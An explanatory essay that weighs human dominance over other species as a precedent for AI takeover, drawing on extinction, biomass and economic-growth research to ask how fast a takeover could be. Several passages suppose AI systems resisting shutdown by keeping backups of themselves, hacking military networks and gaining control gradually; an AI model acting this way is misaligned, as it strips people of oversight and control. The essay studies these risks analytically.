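# The slow rise of human dominance over other species and what it implies for the speed of an AI takeover

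## The argument from human dominance and the objection that it took so long

Human dominance is the control that people have over the land, food and survival of most other large animals. People decide which forests become pasture, how many cattle live and for how long, and whether wolves may return to a valley. No other species has anything like this control, and humans did not have it for most of their existence.

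People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat human dominance over other species as a precedent for an AI takeover. In a takeover, AI systems would gain control of the world's future against human wishes, either by seizing it suddenly or by gradually displacing people from the decisions that matter. Nobody has seen this happen, so they rely on the one known case in which a new kind of mind came to control older kinds. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, collects several well-known versions of the argument. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2015 why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had not switched humanity off, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla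 problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

### The second species argument

The name "second species" comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), an essay on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the broad range of intellectual work people do, might threaten humanity. Ngo writes that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. He argues that AIs will eventually become better than people at the kinds of tasks people rely on to keep that control. If they do not want to obey, humanity "might become only Earth's second most powerful 'species'".

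AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) sets out the reasoning in steps, which in slightly more cautious wording run as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think better and cooperate better.
2. If another "species" appeared that did both better than humans, it would come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI may become such a "species".
4. So AI may come to dominate humans.

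This argument is loose, as its supporters admit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes it as a two-sentence explanation of AI risk, but he calls it "very far from airtight logic".

The four steps leave out what the AI would be trying to do. Ngo fills this gap by defending a longer version. He argues that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will then gain control of humanity's future. He is most confident that people will build AIs this intelligent and least confident that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own. He notes that humans had a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence, and would not have come to dominate other species without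 that drive. An AI with no comparable drive could be far more capable than any person and never try to take over.

The argument's explanation of why humans won also has a gap. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it is not clear that elephants have dominated beetles. The human advantage may also have less to do with clever individuals than with the ability to store and share what individuals find out. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates this with Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Grace writes that human-level intelligence on its own gets "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". Most of what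 Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, and Bob also has a far larger society to cooperate with.

Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people both at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another, so she does not conclude that AI is harmless. If she is right, correcting the history may change little about the outcome. But the correction does change how fast we should expect a takeover to be. If human dominance came from knowledge that built up over generations, it came from a process that takes time, and took humans a very long time.

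### The slowness objection

Critics of the analogy start from that length of time. Their argument also has four steps:

1. Humans needed tens of thousands of years to become dominant, and by some ways of counting hundreds of thousands.
2. AI would have to go through a similar process, so its rise would be slow too.
3. A slow rise leaves people time to notice it and respond.
4. So the human case gives no reason to expect a fast AI takeover, and people could probably head off a slow one.

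The conclusion makes two claims, and the second needs more support. The first is that human history doesn't point to a fast AI takeover. A critic needs little more than the dates to support this, because humans took so long to become dominant. The second is that a slow takeover would be less worrying. To support that, the critic must also show that AI's path would resemble the human one and that people would make use of the time.

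Grace gives serious reasons, based on scale, to think that AI could not skip the slow parts. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. She thinks people are comparing one mind with the output of a whole society when they imagine an AI somewhat smarter than a human quickly inventing better weapons than humanity has, and she puts the error at a factor of about a hundred thousand. Her point applies to a single AI or a handful of them, but she acknowledges that it applies much less to AI systems that are together more capable than a large number of people.

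The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar position for different reasons on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. Erdil attributed the gap between humans and other animals largely to language and culture. An animal has to learn almost everything from raw experience, while a child learns from other people, who have already done much of that learning. Besiroglu added that better reasoning alone does not speed up technology or economic growth very much. Other industries have to make matching innovations, someone has to upgrade the supply chains, and there has to be demand for the new products. If that is right, even a very intelligent AI would have to wait for the rest of the economy.

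Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* also expects AI to advance incrementally, as evolutionary changes did, and to become part of things that already exist, such as a company with a human owner and machine-run operations. It still considers these hybrids the immediate threat, because humans want to dominate even if AI does not. A gradual advance may therefore change the form of the danger without removing it.

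The remaining claim is that people would use the time to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this claim as the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain) could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy and grant it access to weapons of mass destruction. They could refuse at each step, and they could still switch it off at the end. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expressed this intuition in 2016 when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?"

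Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a slow AI takeover. They argue that a superintelligence, once it exists, could raise money on financial markets, break into military networks, keep backups of itself in many places and prepare in advance for a shutdown. A defender of the slowness objection can answer that the time to respond would come earlier, while AI was still becoming more capable. Swoboda and colleagues have a more damaging reply to this, which is that people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and rival developers would then have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI, no leading laboratory joined.

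A gradual change can be hard to recognize, perhaps harder than a sudden one. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that AI will improve continuously and unevenly, with no distinct moment at which AGI arrives, though people may identify its arrival in retrospect, as economists do with recessions. Speed still matters a good deal because people need time to make considered choices, although having time doesn't guarantee that they will respond. AI Impacts lists loss of control through speed alone as a separate argument, along with the counterargument that AI could help people decide faster.

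Defenders of the analogy mostly respond to the slowness objection by disputing the assumption that AI would need anything like as long as humans did. An AI system can think faster than a person, its developers can copy it, and the copies can learn from different experiences at once and combine the results, so AI might go through a comparable process in a small fraction of the time. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, made part of this case to Erdil and Besiroglu, arguing that the ability to copy and merge knowledge exactly could improve collaboration among AIs as much as language and culture improved it among humans.

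A *model* is the program developers get by training an AI system on large amounts of data. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that hold what it has learned. An *instance* is one running copy of the model. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles* explains that copying the weights to a different computer creates another instance. The new instance starts with everything the old one learned in training, whereas a human child starts with almost none of what its parents know. Combining what many instances learn afterwards, called parallel learning, is a separate and harder step.

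### Takeoff and takeover

Both sides speak of AI's "rise", which can mean either takeoff or takeover. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Takeover* concerns who is in control. A fast takeoff does not guarantee a fast takeover, or any takeover.

Ngo illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which one modern human lands in the Stone Age with present-day knowledge and nothing else. Scientific knowledge would make the newcomer far more capable than anyone else alive, as if a takeoff had happened overnight. Yet Ngo very much doubts that this person could take over the Stone Age world.

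The newcomer has one body, which can be in only one place, needs food and sleep, and may die of an infected cut. Messages travel at walking pace, to people who do not share the newcomer's language and have no reason to obey. The newcomer knows that steel exists but has no mine, no furnace, nobody trained to run either, and no tools for making better tools. Ngo's traveller has the knowledge that Grace's Alice lacked, as well as her intelligence, but has no society that could use that knowledge.

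Ngo does not think the same limits would hold AI back. He stresses throughout his essay that AGI will probably be software that can run on many computers, whereas a human mind is tied to a single brain. Such an AI would not be limited to one body, and slow communication would be much less of a problem, since instances on different continents can exchange data in less than a second. AI would also arrive in a world that already has infrastructure such as power stations, chip factories, laboratories and an internet connecting them.

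However, people own that infrastructure, and an AI surrounded by it would not necessarily be able to use it. Grace stresses that people's abilities in a modern society depend on being employed, paid, trusted and protected by law, and that humans may choose not to extend all this to AI. If the income from an AI's work goes to its owner, the AI does not grow richer by working. Blake Richards and three co-authors, whose essay Swoboda and colleagues discuss, add that an AI would at first depend on people for its energy and chips, and so would have a reason to preserve humans. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could get around such barriers by hacking, trading or persuasion. It is much less clear whether a system only moderately better than people could do the same.

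Faster thinking, copying and shared learning therefore bear most directly on takeoff. They suggest that AI might pass human ability quickly. Control could then follow within days, or only after years in which AI systems gain influence through the economy, or never. Ability could also rise slowly over decades, and AI could then seize power in a week. Ngo describes two broad ways AI could gain control. A single AGI could make technological breakthroughs and seize control, or a number of misaligned AGIs (ones whose goals conflict with human goals) could gain influence until they outweigh humans and any AIs still on the human side. He thinks which happens, if either does, depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what AI systems are doing, how tightly they restrict the systems in use, and how well they cooperate politically and economically.

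### What set the human pace

We cannot use the dates of humanity's rise to determine how long an AI takeover would take unless we know why humans took so long. Five factors account for much of the delay.

The human population was small for most of prehistory, so there were few people who might discover something new. The speed of thought hardly changed, since every brain ran at about the same biological rate, slept for a third of the day and took many years to mature. Learning from others was slow because each generation had to learn what the last one knew through speech and imitation, and a skill could be lost when the few people who had mastered it died. Institutions such as laws, markets and states had to develop before large numbers of strangers could act together. Physical work also took time, because crops take a season to grow, ore has to be mined, and thinking faster does not make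 an experiment run faster.

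## How long human dominance took to build

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, and then took barely two centuries to grow from one billion people to eight billion. Both figures come from *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*, an article on diseases that pass from animals to people. Someone who starts the clock with the first members of the species gets a very slow rise to dominance, and someone who starts it with the steam engine gets a very fast one. The main steps in between were:

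| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| About 300,000 | First *Homo sapiens*, in Africa |
| 65,000–44,000 | People reach Australia and New Guinea |
| About 45,000 | People hunt mammoths in northern Siberia |
| 24,000–12,000 | People reach the Americas |
| About 12,000 | Farming begins in south-west Asia, and later elsewhere |
| 7,000–4,000 | People reach the Caribbean islands |
| About 750 | People reach New Zealand |
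| About 250 | Industry begins to grow in Britain |

Farming takes up about the last 4% of this span, and cities and states came later. Industry takes up less than the last 0.1%. Before farming, people had little of the control they now have over other animals' food and survival. But they could kill animals, and their first large effect on other species was probably to wipe many of them out.

### When the large animals disappeared

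Zoologists call large animals *megafauna*, usually meaning species above about 44 kg, though some studies start at 10 kg. Most of the largest land animals are now extinct. The review *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that lived during roughly the last 129,000 years. Only 11 survived to the year 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. Plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates lost very few species over the same period. No other extinction in the past 66 million years fell so heavily on the largest animals.

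The losses came at very different times in different places. Most of Australia's and New Guinea's megafauna disappeared between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Extinctions in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and went on until perhaps 5,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its largest animals about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago.

Fossils are too patchy to show how a species' numbers rose and fell over time, so *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) uses the DNA of 139 large species that are still alive. An animal inherits two copies of its genome, one from each parent. The differences between them indicate how long ago they shared an ancestor, which tends to be more recent in a small population. Researchers can therefore use a single animal's DNA to estimate roughly how many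 of its kind were breeding at different times.

In these histories, populations stay nearly stable for a long time and then collapse. Between a million and 50,000 years ago, the modelled breeding population of the average species fell by about 3%. It fell by about another 89% in the last 50,000 years, so more than 96% of the decline came in the last twentieth of the period. The steep decline began between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, depending on the region. Bergman and colleagues then added estimates for extinct species and for living ones missing from their sample. They estimate that there were about 1.1 billion large wild mammals in the world before the decline and that there are about 80 million now.

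Extinctions also sped up. In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (2020), Andermann, Faurby and colleagues gathered the last known dates of the 351 mammal species, large and small, known to have died out in the past 126,000 years. They found four jumps in the extinction rate. The first two, at 64,000–32,000 and 16,000–9,500 years ago, overlap with the arrival of people in Australia and the Americas. The third came between 2,300 and 600 years ago, and the last between 180 and 120 years ago. At the rate at the start of the period, 351 extinctions would have taken about 1.75 million years, compared with about 810 years at today's rate.

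### People or climate

These dates are evidence of growing human power only if people caused the losses. The climate was also changing as the last ice age deepened and then ended. Researchers have argued for decades about whether people or climate mattered more.

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, tested the two explanations by mapping 177 large mammal species that had disappeared from the world or from a whole continent, across 229 countries and regions. The worst losses should be where the climate changed most if climate was to blame, and where the animals had never met humans or close relatives of humans, such as Neanderthals, if people were. The history of human settlement on its own accounted for 64% of the variation in losses, and the best climate model for 20%. No country in sub-Saharan Africa,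 where humans evolved, lost more than 13% of its large mammal species, while Uruguay lost 78%. Climate made a difference only in Europe and Asia.

Bergman and colleagues ran a similar test over time, fitting a climate model to each species' numbers from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago and using it to predict later numbers. The predictions held up until about 75,000 years ago and then got steadily worse, because the animals declined far more than the climate would suggest. Of the 32 models they compared over the whole period, the best used only the date when people arrived. But the method cannot detect short climatic shocks, and in the Americas the decline seems to have started before the earliest accepted traces of people.

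Andermann and colleagues found that human population size predicted past mammal extinctions with 96% accuracy. They used human numbers to simulate the loss of species over time, and the score measures how closely the simulated losses matched the recorded ones, not the share of extinct species that the model identified. A model with a constant extinction rate scores 59%, and one that uses global temperature scores 64%, which is not a significant improvement. The result is therefore strong evidence against temperature as the main cause, but weaker evidence about how people caused the extinctions. The area of land that people occupied predicts the losses just as well as their numbers do, and other quantities that stayed low for a long time and then climbed would probably do well too.

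The evidence that climate caused the extinctions is stronger within particular regions. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used radiocarbon dates to estimate how many people and large animals lived in North America at different times. They found that animal numbers followed the climate but had no relationship to human numbers. Their data came from *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018), which had linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. Other archaeologists objected that nobody can estimate populations accurately for the crucial period, between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. Stewart and his co-authors stood by their finding in a 2022 reply. If the objection is right, these data cannot settle whether hunting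 or climate caused the extinctions.

The evidence from south-east Australia is the hardest to reconcile with the view that people alone caused the extinctions. Saltré, Chadoeuf and colleagues (2019), in *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns*, divided the region into a grid and estimated when the megafauna disappeared from each square and when people arrived. People and megafauna overlapped in about 81% of the squares. None of the factors the researchers tested explained when the animals disappeared from those squares, but the direction in which the losses spread matched a combination of human movement, rainfall and the supply of fresh water. In the other 19%, people seem to have arrived thousands of years after the animals had gone, too late to have hunted them, and rainfall, fresh water and the spread of desert explained the timing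 almost completely. Earlier arrivals in some of these places may have gone undetected, though, because Australia has fewer than one dated archaeological site for every 4,000 square kilometres.

Svenning and colleagues answer the climate explanation by pointing to earlier ice ages. The same cycle of ice ages has run for about a million years, and several earlier ones were at least as harsh as the last, yet none wiped out the large animals. Elephants and their relatives lived through enormous changes in climate, for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America, and vanished from both only after modern humans arrived. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical places, so the end of the ice age should not have deprived them of habitat. Lake and swamp sediments also preserve spores of fungi that grow on dung, and at one Australian site these spores drop sharply about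 41,000 years ago, when the climate was steady.

The human case also has a gap in its evidence, because archaeologists have found no site in Australia or New Guinea where people killed megafauna. One possible piece of evidence was a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia, but in 2025 *Australia's First Peoples* concluded that someone made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils. Specialists also disagree about whether climate or people caused the extinctions. *Destructive by nature?*, an essay from the same year, cites two recent modelling studies that reached opposite conclusions.

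The worldwide pattern of extinctions is very hard to explain without people. Climate can account for a period of heavy losses on one continent, but it does not explain why the losses came tens of thousands of years apart and so often followed human arrival. Climate probably made some regional losses worse. If so, people at that time were less powerful, and human dominance came later, than one would infer from a simple count of lost species.

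### Australia and New Zealand

The time between the arrival of people and the loss of the large animals varied widely. For Australia, the best-known estimate comes from Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*. They analysed 659 dated fossils from 16 groups of large animals. The youngest known fossil of a group is almost certainly older than its last living member, so they used statistical models to estimate when each group died out. On their figures, people arrived about 55,600 years ago and extinctions peaked about 42,100 years ago, an interval of about 13,500 years, with a plausible range of 7,300 to 19,000.

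The length of that interval depends on which evidence we use. If we take the youngest fossils at face value, it shrinks to less than 5,000 years. The arrival date is also disputed. In 2025, *Genomic evidence supports the “long chronology” for the peopling of Sahul* used DNA passed down through mothers to argue that people had settled Australia and New Guinea by about 60,000 years ago, which would stretch the interval to about 18,000 years. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*, published in 2026, points out that other genetic estimates put settlement within the last 50,000 years, consistent with the archaeological evidence for widespread occupation. That would cut the interval to 8,000 years or less.

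The Australian figure also covers an entire continent. It runs from the first human landing to the peak of the losses across Australia, and people needed much of that time to spread out. In any one valley, the animals may have died out far less than 13,500 years after people arrived.

New Zealand's moa were flightless birds, the largest of which weighed more than 200 kg. Allentoft, Heller and colleagues (2014) established in *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* that moa were not already dying out when people came. Perry, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) dated the extinction in *A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa*, using the 111 most reliable of 653 radiocarbon dates for moa remains. They dated the arrival of people from the droppings of Pacific rats, which came with the settlers, and from seeds the rats had gnawed.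 They found that moa became too scarce to hunt about 150 years after settlement and died out after about 200. The largest and smallest species disappeared at about the same time, even at sites hundreds of kilometres apart.

Holdaway and colleagues (2014), in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa*, calculate that New Zealand had no more than 2,000 people, or about one for every 100 square kilometres, when moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. According to the University of Otago's announcement, *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014), about 400 settlers founded the population, which stayed below 1,500 during the peak of the hunting. The settlers began eating moa after a volcanic eruption in about 1314, and the last birds died in the mountains within a decade or so of 1425.

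Perry's team favours an earlier arrival, in the mid-thirteenth century, and a smaller founding group. In Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014), they start with about 58,000 moa and 100 people, whose numbers grow by 1% a year. To wipe out the moa within 200 years, each person would have had to take only about five birds a year. On those assumptions, the people of New Zealand lived a total of about 63,000 person-years over the two centuries, as many as a town of 63,000 people lives in one year.

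Moa were unusually easy to exterminate because they bred slowly and had evolved without humans. Australia is also nearly thirty times the size of New Zealand, and the Polynesians who settled New Zealand burned forest and brought dogs and rats. But the two groups of settlers also had very different technology. The first Australians arrived with stone tools tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. The Polynesians had ocean-going canoes, crops, domestic animals and navigation methods that their ancestors had developed over many generations. They could not have reached New Zealand without these, though they may not have needed them to kill moa.

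Even where people arrived late, extinction could take thousands of years. People reached Madagascar between 10,000 and 4,000 years ago, according to the estimates Andermann and colleagues use, and its largest animals lasted until about 1,000 years ago. In South America, the sites where people killed megafauna span about 10,000 years. Svenning and colleagues therefore reject the "blitzkrieg" theory, in which hunters swept across whole continents and killed off the megafauna almost at once. They expect a drawn-out process, because human numbers and technology were growing while the animals declined. Displacement was fast in New Zealand, but that was not typical.

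### The weight of people, livestock and wild mammals

Extinction is an incomplete measure of dominance. The hunters who wiped out the moa lost an important source of food, and they had much less control over other animals than a modern farmer has over cattle. We can measure today's kind of control better by comparing *biomass*, the combined weight of all the living animals in a group.

In the 1850s, wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as all people and their domesticated mammals. These estimates come from *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon of the Weizmann Institute in Israel. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals weigh about 60 million, according to the institute's own summary. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025)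 reports that wild animals made up roughly 5% of the weight of all mammals by 2020.

Movement has changed even more. Milo (2025) estimates how much animal weight moves around the planet. Human movement has grown about 40-fold since 1850 and is now about 40 times that of all wild birds, wild land mammals and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. By either measure, much of the human lead over wild animals is less than two centuries old.

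Researchers disagree even about the total weight of wild mammals today. Critics led by Santini proposed a method that gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, nearly as much as the Weizmann estimate for all wild mammals on land and at sea. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reply to Santini et al* that this implies unreasonably high populations, since about 85% of the weight comes from only ten species.

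The estimates for the distant past differ far more. Our World in Data puts land mammals at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. On those figures, hunters removed at most a quarter of the total before farming spread, and most of the decline in wild mammals came afterwards. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (Manzano, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) argues that such baselines are much too low. It compares an influential older estimate of about 200 million tonnes with a later one of about 800 million, which was checked against methane trapped in ancient ice. Its own estimate, based on the density of animals in present-day grazing lands, is about 700 million.

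Bergman and colleagues' main estimate is equivalent to about 200 million tonnes of living animals. The estimate rose about a hundredfold when they recalculated it using nineteenth-century evidence that there were once about 30 million bison and 27 million elephants. They add that competition between species and harsh conditions may have kept the true figure lower.

How much of the displacement counts as recent depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is low, prehistoric hunters caused a modest part of the decline in wild animals, and farming and industry caused most of the rest. With a high baseline, hunters may have removed hundreds of millions of tonnes of wild animals before anyone kept cattle, and livestock have since largely replaced that lost mass. The figures since 1850 are more reliable, though the Weizmann team warns that its historical estimates also rely on limited data.

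People can now also let wild animals come back. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's grey wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s and its beavers by more than 16,000%, which they attribute to people's growing tolerance of large animals. A Stone Age band could kill a wolf or drive it away, but it could not control the wolf population of a whole continent.

### How much of the rise was slow

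For roughly the first 250,000 of their 300,000 years, modern humans had little measurable effect on the world's large animals. They may have had some effect in Africa and Eurasia, where large animals declined slightly before the main collapse, but earlier human species or the climate could also explain the decline. During this time people were developing the skills that later let them live almost anywhere.

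People displaced other animals over the last 50,000 years, one landmass at a time, so no single group of animals faced them for that whole period and then suddenly lost. On each landmass, the displacement took between about two centuries and well over ten thousand years. Even the 13,500 years in Australia are only about 4.5% of the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and the 200 years in New Zealand are less than 0.1%. The kind of control people have today came later, beginning with the first herds and fields, and people and their livestock came to outweigh wild mammals only around the middle of the nineteenth century.

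So most of the time went into build-up, and displacement could be quick once a capable group of people arrived. The two overlapped, because people kept improving their tools and growing in number while they displaced other animals. But critics who say that human dominance took hundreds of thousands of years are mostly counting the build-up. The moa had no contact with people during the build-up and were gone about 200 years after the first settlers landed. Africa's large animals lived alongside humans throughout it and fared best. They may have had time to adapt, or the most vulnerable species may have died out too early to appear in these counts.

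## Number of minds: human population growth and the copying of AI systems

For most of humanity's rise to dominance, there were very few people. About a million were alive 300,000 years ago. By 10,000 BC there were about 4 million, roughly the population of Los Angeles today, but spread over six continents. With so few people, there were few chances for anyone to think of a better spear or a way to store seeds.

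Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) presents a mathematical model of how population and technology are linked, using population estimates that go back a million years. The model starts from the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Ten people who share a loaf get a tenth of it each, but all ten can use the same recipe in full. Inventing the recipe also takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million will use it. So a larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from what each of them finds.

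### Kremer's model

Kremer combines this with Thomas Malthus's argument that the food supply limits population. The simplest version of the model has three steps:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to population. If A is the level of technology, A′ is its increase per year, P is the population and g is the average person's research productivity, then A′/A = gP.
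2. Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until income per person has fallen back to subsistence. This happens because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Kremer writes total output as A × P^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Income per person then stays at subsistence only if P grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A.
3. Combining the two steps gives P′/P = gP/(1−α). The growth rate of the population is proportional to the population itself.

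Land's share of output is 1−α, and Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate for it. At that value, technology that is 1% better can support about 3% more people.

If one person in a million has a useful idea each year, a world of 4 million people gets 4 ideas a year and a world of 400 million gets 400. If every idea improves technology by the same small percentage, the larger world makes as much progress in a year as the smaller one makes in a century, and its population also grows a hundred times as fast. In Kremer's data, the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC were increasing by 0.0045% a year, enough to double in about 15,000 years. The model therefore predicts that 400 million people would increase by 0.45% a year, enough to double in about 150 years. The 425 million people alive in 1500 were increasing by about 0.25% a year, enough to double in about 280 years. The prediction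 is too high by a factor of nearly two, which is fairly close for such a simple model over 11,500 years.

Growth of this kind is much faster than exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. In Kremer's model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 8,000 years, the second takes 4,000 and the third 2,000, so any number of doublings fit within 16,000 years. This is called hyperbolic growth, and its formula gives an infinite population on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, presumably joking, calculated that date as Friday 13 November 2026.

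That day has now passed, and the population stopped following the formula long ago. Its growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Kremer argues that technology eventually improved faster than population could keep up, so people became richer. In his account, people above a certain income have fewer children as they get richer, so more ideas no longer led to more people.

### Evidence from isolated regions

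Kremer finds that, across 37 periods since a million BC, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth per year. This correlation could have other causes, since much else about human life was also changing, so he looks for populations that had no contact with one another.

The end of the last ice age created a natural test of whether population drives technology. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had connected several parts of the world. People in the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island then developed almost entirely separately until European ships arrived. If population drives technology, the largest regions should have advanced furthest, because they started with the most people. Kremer calculated how densely populated each region should have become by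 1500, after choosing the parameter g in his model to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | matched by choice of g |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the four regions with surviving populations would fall in this order by chance one time in 24.

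The comparison covers only four or five regions, and they differed in more than size. For example, a larger landmass has more plant and animal species that people might domesticate. The model also predicts a population density for the Americas that is only about a sixth of the actual figure. The comparison still supports a link between population and progress, and it is more persuasive than the correlation over time because the regions could not copy one another.

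The size of the effect is less certain. Kremer discusses a variant by the economist Charles Jones, in which A′/A = gP/A^(1−φ). If φ is 1, this is the original equation. If φ is less than 1, each improvement makes the next proportional improvement harder, so a steady growth rate requires a growing number of researchers. In the extreme case where φ is zero, every invention adds the same fixed amount to technology, and a hundred times as many people would give a growth rate only about 22 times as high. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, population increased about 106-fold and its growth rate about 55-fold, which is between what the original equation and the extreme case predict.

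More minds speed up progress in both Kremer's and Jones's models. But in Jones's, a hundred times as many researchers produce less than a hundred times the progress, and the benefit fades unless the number of researchers keeps growing. Kremer acknowledges that income and institutions can matter more than population over shorter periods, and gives India and China as examples of populous countries with low research productivity.

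### Growth modes and the limits of the data

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the long acceleration differently. He divides history into a few growth modes, long periods when world product, the value of everything people produce, grows at a steady rate. In his preferred version of the model, published in a 2000 revision, world product doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years once they farmed. The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, the actual economy was doubling only about every 15 years. He thinks this was because the change from farming to industry was still under way.

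Farming growth was about 250 times as fast as hunting growth, and industrial growth is about 140 times as fast as farming growth. Hanson calculates that if another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks for a year would end the year about 67 million times as large. Hanson admits that it is hard to see how this could happen, though he notes that computer hardware had been doubling in power every one to two years for decades. A later version of the paper puts the next doubling time in "days, not years".

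Hanson's forecast depends heavily on which curve he fits to the past. A second curve fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. There are also only two changes of mode in human history to learn from, the change from hunting to farming and the change from farming to industry. Hanson gets a third by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, but brain size is not an economic quantity. Two or three past changes are weak evidence of how large the next one will be, or whether there will be one.

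In an analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman returned to the idea of continuous acceleration but added random shocks. In his model, the growth rate of world product tends to rise as the economy gets larger, while shocks such as the Black Death and the world wars push it up or down. He illustrates the acceleration with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36.

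Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world product since 10,000 BC. In the median projection from 2019, output becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He doesn't expect this to happen, since resources are finite and new technology takes time to spread. When he adds exhaustible natural resources to the model, the boom turns into a collapse. He concludes that the long-term path of the economy is unstable, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

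The model also fits parts of the record badly. Growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories Roodman simulated from the data up to 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high. The industrial revolution therefore looks more like a break with the past than a smooth acceleration, which somewhat supports Hanson's description.

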